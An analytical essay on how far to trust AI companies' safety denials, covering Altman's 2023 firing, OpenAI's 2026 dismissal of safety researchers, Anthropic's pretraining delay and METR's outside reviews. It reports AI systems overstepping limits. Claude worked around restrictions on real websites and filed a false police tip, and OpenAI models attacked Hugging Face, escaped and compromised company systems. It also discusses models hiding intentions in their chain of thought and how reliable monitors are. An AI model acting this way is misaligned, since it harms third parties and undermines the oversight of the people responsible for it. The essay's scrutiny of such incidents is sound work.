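Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, voted to remove Altman, left the board when he returned, and gave their side in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports an interview in which Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company, and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

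Part of Toner's account supports the denials. She rejected the popular theory that a technical advance had frightened the board, and described a dispute that was largely about power. She said that after she co-wrote a paper comparing OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

But some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. According to the news summary *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The blog post *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) lists "inaccurate information about the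 small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI among the old board's complaints. The quoted words appear to be Toner's.

Suppose a hotel's owners dismiss the manager for falsely telling them that the fire alarms had passed an inspection. They could truthfully say the reason was dishonesty, and they might even think the alarms work. But most guests would feel misled if the owners announced that the dismissal had nothing to do with fire safety.

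Toner and McCauley had lost a public fight and had reason to make their decision look principled. They also had a policy argument to make, writing in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." Still, they know their own motives better than anyone else does, and Toner's emphasis on trust matches what the board wrote in 2023.

The new board replied in the same magazine a few days later. As Kachwala reports in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, it pointed to WilmerHale's finding that the decision had not come from concerns about matters such as the pace of development. It added that in six months of almost daily contact it had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". That is decent evidence of how Altman treated the new directors but weak evidence of how he had treated the old ones,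 because a chief executive who has just lost his job over his candour has good reason to be more careful with the next board. The reply also left unresolved the specific claim about the three enhancements, which should be easy to check against the safety board's records.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Another of the old board's grievances led to a separate denial, which turned out to be false. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, described a 2022 Microsoft test in India to *The New York Times*. According to the version republished by NZ Herald, he said Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval first. The safety board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, he said, and did nothing to stop a wider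 release.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, while Microsoft had run the test and could look up which model it used, so most readers would reasonably have believed Microsoft. Suppose a reader thought Kokotajlo's claim was 60% likely to be right, and that Microsoft was four times as likely to issue such a flat denial if the claim was wrong as if it was right. The denial would then have lowered the reader's estimate to 27%. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), a newsletter by an experienced technology journalist, gave the India test as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and added that Microsoft denied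 it. It warned that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed, but noted that confidentiality agreements might be keeping employees from saying more.

Microsoft later confirmed that the model it had tested on Bing in India was GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The claim that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's approval still rests on Kokotajlo and on *The New Yorker*, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test.

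The original denial may have been an honest mistake. In early 2023, when users were reporting disturbing conversations with the new Bing, Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. A press officer who found the records of that older test and stopped looking could have concluded that Kokotajlo had confused the two. But Shaw's statement covered every OpenAI model, so supporting it required checking all the Indian tests up to the end of 2022.

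Microsoft had also given readers the wrong impression in a more careful document, its response to the British government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) dates to 26 October. Microsoft described the joint safety board and wrote that it had used this review process "with respect to several frontier models, including GPT-4." As far as anyone knows, that is true, but a reader would naturally assume that the review came before the public used GPT-4, because Microsoft had just explained that such reviews take place before a model's first release.

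The test matters for Altman's dismissal because he reportedly left it out of a briefing to the board. According to *The New Yorker*, as Mowshowitz recounts, Altman had briefed the directors for hours when an employee stopped McCauley on her way out of the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Madhyamam's account offers a possible defence. It says OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the test when it took place, so Altman may have been unaware of it too. But by the time of the meeting, at least one employee knew enough to call it a breach, so it is somewhat hard to believe that no one had told Altman.

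### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The reasons for Altman's dismissal were a side issue, but Musk's lawyers used them to attack Altman's honesty, so the jury heard from people who had rarely spoken publicly about the dismissal.

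Murati's testimony came closest to the subject of Lightcap's denial. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that this was incorrect. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were not the same thing" (quoted in Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). Her account establishes a discrepancy but doesn't rule out that Altman had misunderstood his lawyers, though she also testified that he was at times deceptive with her and others.

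She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", and did not describe it as a worry about safety. She had wanted him to stay because she feared the company would fall apart without him. This makes it harder to dismiss her as one of the plotters, although she now runs a competing AI company. Her evidence supports both sides of the argument over the denial, because her complaint was about honesty but her clearest example was about a safety review.

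McCauley gave a similar deposition, citing "buckets of concerns" that included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. She said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. Lightcap's phrase "breakdown in communication" sounds like a description of a recent event, which doesn't fit well with a year of growing distrust.

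Some of the other testimony carries less weight. Shivon Zilis, a former director, confirmed that board members had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with them, but she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said no board could accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely claimed that none was required, even if the model proved safe. Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that this had happened with GPT-4 Turbo, so his answer is not evidence that it did.

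After Musk's lawyers confronted him with the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner, Altman said on the witness stand, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he also denied stealing a charity and argued that OpenAI could not have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI as a nonprofit.

The trial didn't resolve any of this. On 18 May the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so OpenAI's victory is not evidence that Altman was candid with his board. The witnesses testified under oath, but that does not make their testimony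 a finding against him.

### Literal truth, implication and timing

The statements hold up very differently against this record.

| Statement | Taken literally | What a reader would probably infer |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcap, November 2023: the decision was not a response to "anything related to" safety practices | Doubtful | The directors had no worries connected with safety |
| Shear, November 2023: no "specific disagreement on safety" | Probably true | The same |
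| OpenAI's summary, March 2024: no concerns about "product safety or security" | Probably true | The loss of trust had nothing to do with safety reviews |
| Microsoft, October 2023: the safety board's process covered GPT-4 | Apparently true | No member of the public used GPT-4 before the review |
| Shaw, June 2024: no OpenAI model in the Indian tests | False | Kokotajlo was wrong |

Lightcap's phrase "anything related to" is very broad, and whether OpenAI's models went through their required reviews is surely related to its safety practices. This weakens the defense that a board that dismisses a chief executive for misreporting safety approvals is responding to the misreporting and not to the safety practices, just as a company that dismisses someone for lying about expenses isn't responding to its own financial practices. Whether Lightcap was right also depends on how much the safety examples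 mattered to the directors, compared with, say, Altman's alleged campaign against Toner. If they would have voted the same way without those examples, he was roughly right, though more or less by luck.

If OpenAI's investors had sued over the three denials of a safety motive, another question would have been whether the denials were half-truths. Each offers a different reason in place of safety, either a lack of trust or communication or something unnamed, without mentioning that this reason might overlap with safety.

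A reader in November 2023 could not have known about the three enhancements or the Indian test. But Lightcap's memo was visibly weak on the day it was sent, so it should have barely changed that reader's opinion. By Monday, Shear's post gave some reason to doubt that a single safety dispute had caused the dismissal. The board had also complained about its ability to oversee the company, which gave readers some reason to wonder what it had been unable to oversee.

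The March 2024 summary justified a larger change in belief. Many people had speculated that the directors had seen something terrifying in the lab, but after a review of 30,000 documents that theory deserved very little credence. Toner rejected it two months later. That left the question of whether the directors thought Altman had misled them about safety, and her interview was the first detailed evidence that they did. By June 2024, her account was better evidence of the board's reasons than Lightcap's memo, because she had voted as a director and he was an executive who had been guessing.

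By spring 2026, sworn evidence from Murati and McCauley supported the general picture, but the most useful documents were still not public. Before the vote, Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material to show the other directors why Altman should go. He sent these memos as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. According to Tech Brew's summary of the magazine's findings, the directors acted on allegations that Altman had misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety protocols. When Mowshowitz wrote about the memos that April, the public could not check how many of the pages dealt with safety.

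## Denials by AI developers in 2026

The evidence about Altman's dismissal took years to come out. The denials that AI developers made in 2026 are only weeks or months old, and most of the evidence about them comes from the companies themselves or from people who have just left them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a program manager on its safety team. At first the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It did not yet deny having any other reason.

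On 9 October, the day after the three published an open letter, OpenAI posted from its newsroom account on X that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust", ABC News reported.

OpenAI cited an internal investigation as evidence. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the investigation had uncovered a significant breach. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't disclose what they were. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, such as protecting the privacy of the people they dismiss, but without them readers can't check the company's conclusion against its findings.

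The researchers gave more detail. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told the company's safety oversight bodies that they had acted within their jobs and within the norms of the time. Their accounts differ from one another:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. He says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
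- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

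OpenAI says the policies were "clear", while the researchers say that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". Dated copies of the policies would show which description is more accurate, but not why OpenAI enforced the policies by dismissing people instead of warning them.

Later reports were more specific about the suspected breach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. It also mentions the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which would have made any company more nervous about leaks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal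 phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Using disappearing messages is poor evidence for either side. A leaker would use them, but so would a careful person discussing sensitive work, and Sutskever used them in 2023 to send his fellow directors the case against Altman. Disappearing messages also erase the record that could have cleared the researchers. If OpenAI had a rule against using them for work, using them would be a violation no matter what they contained.

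Even several proven violations might be weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. Suppose a thorough search of email and phones would show that 80% of employees had broken some rule. If OpenAI had picked three people because it disliked their safety work, it would still find violations by all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). If the search would catch only 10% of employees, three randomly chosen people would all be caught only once in a thousand times, and it would be much more likely that evidence of wrongdoing had led OpenAI to these three. Telling these cases apart would require knowing what started the investigation and how many other people OpenAI searched.

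The denial should change a reader's view very little. OpenAI knows why it dismissed the three researchers, so its detection rate is close to 1 and the likelihood ratio is f/a. Few companies would admit to dismissing researchers for raising safety concerns. If OpenAI would issue a denial in 90% of cases where its motive was innocent and 80% of cases where it wasn't, a reader who was 50% sure that it dismissed them for raising concerns should now be 47% sure.

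The denial could also be literally true without answering the main complaint. None of the three says OpenAI cited a warning they had given. They describe a dispute over how safety staff may share information with outsiders, which OpenAI could honestly classify as a confidentiality matter.

OpenAI has been in similar disputes before. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false". In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for leaking, after he had shared a document with outside researchers. He says the company told him that a memo he had written about its security was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI has said his concerns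 did not lead to his dismissal. These cases make the researchers' account somewhat more plausible. But safety staff dismissed for misconduct also have a reason to say they were dismissed for their safety work, and reporters are more likely to cover those who say so.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took up the case on 29 October. Constantin reports that they sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups, because the answer would help show whether the company applied its rules evenly. In calling the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", the lawmakers assumed part of what they were asking. Unlike a subpoena, their letter can't compel OpenAI to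 answer.

The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar didn't mention warnings from two employees. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that the employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The omission isn't evidence of why OpenAI dismissed anyone, but it is a reason to ask the company specific questions and notice which ones it skips.

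### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his denial of 30 November under his own name, in an essay that also explained the measures the company was taking. He wrote that these were not a response to "any safety or security incidents", or to a credible worry that one had taken place. Anthropic said it was delaying pretraining until January to improve security and alignment first, though smaller-scale research continues. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

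Read literally, Amodei's statement means only that no incident caused the delay. An unnoticed incident can't cause a decision, so weak monitoring could not make this claim false. Whether the narrow claim is credible therefore depends almost entirely on Amodei's honesty. A reader who takes the statement to mean "nothing has gone wrong" is also relying on Anthropic's monitoring.

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer may also have contributed to the delay months later without "prompting" it. They were failures of both security and alignment, the two things Anthropic now wanted time to improve, and could easily have made its leaders more cautious. The best evidence of what prompted the delay would be the first written proposal for it, including its date and reasons.

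The delay doesn't help settle the question. Anthropic is giving up enough to suggest that it takes some risk seriously, but a company with a hidden incident would have at least as much reason to stop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic could want six weeks to secure its systems even if the delay barely changed when those capabilities arrived, though someone who finds the benefit too small might suspect another cause.

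Because Anthropic had just listed its shares, Amodei had stronger reasons than most executives both to be careful and to reassure people. By 5 December, anyone who knew the statement was false had had only five days to say so.

### Incidents that came to light late

On 9 October, the day of OpenAI's denial, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

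If somebody had asked Anthropic in August whether its models had ever contacted the police, an honest employee could have said no. Other incidents took longer to find. Staff discovered the January break-in in August, about seven months later.

How often such a delay would make an honest denial false depends on how often incidents happen and how long they take to discover. If incidents happen at a steady average rate, the average number undiscovered at any time is that rate multiplied by the average time to discovery. With one incident a month and a two-month delay, an average of two are undiscovered. If incidents occur independently, the chance that none is undiscovered is e^−2, or 14%. The table gives that chance for other rates.

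| Incidents per year | Two months to discover | Seven months to discover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 56% |
| 4 | 51% | 10% |
| 12 | 14% | Under 1% |

A company that has four incidents a year and takes two months to find each one could honestly say "we know of no undisclosed incidents", but about half the time there would be one it had not yet found. Recorded delays are probably underestimates, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found.

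A developer can vouch more safely for older periods than for recent ones. If the time taken to discover an incident follows an exponential distribution with an average of two months, 61% of the incidents from a month ago are still undiscovered, but only 5% of those from six months ago. In December, "we have found no incidents from before June" is therefore a much stronger assurance than "we have had no incidents", even when both rest on the same search.

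A company can reduce the number of incidents or the time it takes to find them. Anthropic tried to reduce the number by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI worked on finding incidents sooner. According to Constantin, it said in late October that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the data. That would be a big improvement, but the replay tested the monitors on a case OpenAI already understood. Even in a blind test, one success out of one would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%.

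### The gap in Anthropic's misuse filters

In its August 2026 risk report, a published argument about how much risk its models pose, Anthropic disclosed that some traffic to its models had long run without the filters meant to catch biological misuse. The company said a review had found no evidence of concerning misuse, but admitted that it was now less sure that no similar gaps existed.

This is more credible than a bare denial, partly because Anthropic admitted the failure in the same document, which a company that wanted only to look safe would have preferred to leave out. But the admission is not evidence that the review was thorough. To judge that, a reader needs to know how much of the traffic the reviewers could still examine, how they looked for misuse, and what they counted as "concerning".

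Sampling would be a weak method here, because serious misuse is rare and a single case could matter. Suppose ten million conversations had gone unfiltered, and reviewers read 3,000 of them at random and found no misuse. By the rule of three, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a thousand involved misuse, but there could still be almost 10,000 such conversations. An automated search of all ten million would be far better, if someone had measured how many known cases it catches.

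The importance of the review also depends on how likely misuse was in the first place. If the traffic came mostly from customers whose identity and work Anthropic knew, misuse was unlikely, and a weak review would do less harm. If it came from anonymous accounts, most of the reassurance has to come from the review. A filter can stop the model from answering, but a later review can at best find misuse after the model has answered.

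Anthropic's admission about other gaps follows from how long this one lasted. Before the discovery, a reader could reason that the company would have noticed any traffic running without filters. Suppose the chance of another gap is 10% before anyone looks. If the company's routine checks catch 90% of gaps, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If they catch only 20%, it lowers the chance to about 8%. A long-lasting gap is evidence that the catch rate is closer to 20% than to 90%, so Anthropic's old statements that all was well deserve less trust now than when it made them.

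The disclosure came in a formal report with room for such qualifications. METR wrote in November that the same report had understated how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. That criticism doesn't concern the filters, but it is a reminder that a company can be frank about one problem and too reassuring about another in the same document.

### When nobody contradicts a denial

People often believe a denial more readily when no employee contradicts it. How much that silence should count depends on how willing employees are to speak. If n employees know that a denial is false, and each would independently say so publicly with probability s, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − s)^n.

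Suppose 20 employees would know about a safety problem if there were one. If each has a 10% chance of speaking out, all of them will stay silent only 12% of the time, and their silence should lower a reader's belief in a problem from 30% to 5%. If each has a 1% chance, they will all stay silent 82% of the time, and the reader's belief should fall only to 26%. In practice, silence is even weaker evidence because the employees' decisions aren't independent. They have the same employer, and a fear that keeps one of them quiet probably affects the others too.

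For years, OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements made former employees unlikely to speak publicly about problems. Because the agreements were also secret, outsiders didn't know to discount former employees' silence. When the terms came out in May 2024, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But the threat of losing shares could have kept people silent without OpenAI ever carrying it out.

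Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that the company was removing them, would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns, and would let anyone who had signed one say so.

Employees can still have reasons to stay silent after a company removes a clause restricting what they can say. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. Six of the 13 signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline can help a company fix a problem, but it doesn't inform the public. The Office of Senator Schatz published a letter asking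 whether OpenAI followed the strict non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

In August 2024, after OpenAI had dropped the clauses, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what researchers could publish.

The October 2026 dismissals may have had a similar effect, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", and that employees couldn't tell what was allowed if conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier could now get them dismissed. They were poorly placed to measure this from outside and had an interest in saying it. Still, it would be surprising if nobody at OpenAI became more cautious after three colleagues left without a public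 explanation. If OpenAI's denial is true, the dismissals have made it harder to confirm, because colleagues who could support either account now have more reason to keep quiet. The researchers asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals.

OpenAI's employees do speak up about some things. According to the researchers' letter, 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing a petition about policy is safer than signing a statement that one's employer has lied about a particular event. Such a statement may require disclosing confidential information and can be traced to the few people who have it.

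That makes silence especially weak evidence about decisions at the top of a company. Perhaps five people would know if an undisclosed incident had caused Anthropic's delay. If each had a 1% chance of contradicting Amodei in public, there would be a 95% chance that all five stayed silent. They may also own shares that would fall in value if they spoke.

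## What outside reviewers have been able to say about AI labs

Because employees seldom contradict a company's denial, readers have to rely more on outsiders whom the company lets in. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has done the closest thing to assurance work at the leading AI developers. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, an assessment of how much Anthropic's research was speeding up, an investigation of an incident at OpenAI, and a report covering four companies. No professional standard governs this work. METR negotiates the terms with each company and publishes many of them, so readers can compare them with what an auditor would need.

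### The first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its pilot report on sabotage risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and finished in late October. It saw the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team, sample test data and written answers to its questions. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low.

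METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, much as an auditor asks managers for a signed letter. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered, perhaps sincerely, that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

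METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence. If one employee in five would have known that an answer was wrong, one interview had a 20% chance of reaching such a person, and ten would have had an 89% chance.

In a recommendation that applies to negative assurances generally, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that statements about "not finding any concerning incidents" would be more convincing. Nine months later, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins it had failed to notice.

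In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several supporting claims weak. Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected that there was more. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. But nobody then knew about the January break-in. The break-in happened in a test environment, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement, but it shows how little a lack of known incidents can mean.

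### A survey that could not support its conclusion

METR's May 2026 review is probably its most useful for judging reassuring statements. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

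METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in Anthropic's employee survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and in the table with the key question it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that employees could judge such things well, because its own experiments had shown that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

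Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the other 11, although some could have misread the question too. If each had a 20% chance of having misread it in a way that made the model look weaker, there was a 91% chance that at least one had. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

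Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. When METR asked what had happened in the follow-ups with participants, Anthropic said in correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one didn't directly answer. One response out of 16 makes little difference to the total, but a reader of Anthropic's report had no way to discover the error.

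METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own measurements of the model and the lack of credible reports that anyone had used the model to automate a scientific field. It wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

An auditor's standard wording could have hidden this distinction. An auditor who finds enough evidence elsewhere can truthfully report that nothing suggests the company's claim is wrong, and readers may assume that the company had good grounds for it. METR instead rated each of Anthropic's main claims separately for its reasoning, its presentation of the evidence and whether METR agreed with it. The headline "Outside reviewer agrees risk is very low" would have been accurate but would have left out the more important finding.

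The review ran from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic had the right to redact it or veto its publication, but made no redactions. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had vetoed publication, outsiders could at least have noticed that the review never appeared. Anthropic planned to correct a mistake in its report, and METR published one review of the original report and another that anticipated the corrections. METR recommended the first to readers, which kept the mistake on the record.

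### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders study what the models had done and why. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research and under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the test had contributed to the models' behaviour. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded unauthorised message boards that its models had used in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication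 and did not check its claims.

METR's findings can't settle California's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents, because METR had agreed not to examine how well the company's oversight worked. In this respect the investigation resembles an agreed-upon procedures engagement, though METR interpreted its findings much more freely than an accountant would.

On its first visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which METR had already seen. METR could return only because OpenAI chose to invite it, and if it had published after the two days originally planned, it would have seen fewer than a quarter of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it eventually reviewed.

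METR then tested whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from a separate record of the models' communications and looked for the transcript in which a model had written each one. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Auditors similarly trace items from one record to another to find what is missing. But OpenAI supplied both records, and METR could not search the company's systems itself.

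The transcripts were much too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it. METR explained that it could not have covered so much material in the time available without AI, which is true, but more time would have reduced the problem.

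METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It spent the credits studying OpenAI's own data, so they probably created less of a conflict of interest than its need for future access did. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". It also worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

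Auditors would call this a self-interest threat. METR deserves credit for disclosing it, but didn't say in the footnote which judgments it affected. A cautious reader might assume that METR settled borderline questions of tone and emphasis in OpenAI's favour, and might therefore rely more on METR's specific factual findings.

### Public and private versions of the same claim

METR had far more time for its work at Anthropic that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR again took no payment but used free model access, mostly for data analysis. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would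 not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The main evidence left for the public is an analysis of benchmark scores, which puts the speed-up at 1.9 times. Other versions of the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A reader with only these figures could reasonably doubt that the pace of progress had doubled. Believing METR's estimate therefore partly means trusting its interpretation of documents the public cannot read.

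Access to private documents mattered even more in a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been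 more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not simply false. But it stated a firm limit, while the company privately had an uncertain estimate close to that limit. If Anthropic thought there was a 60% chance that the true factor was below two, "not yet" left out a 40% chance that the sentence was wrong. METR's correction appeared almost four months after the date the claim described. Five days after the correction, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

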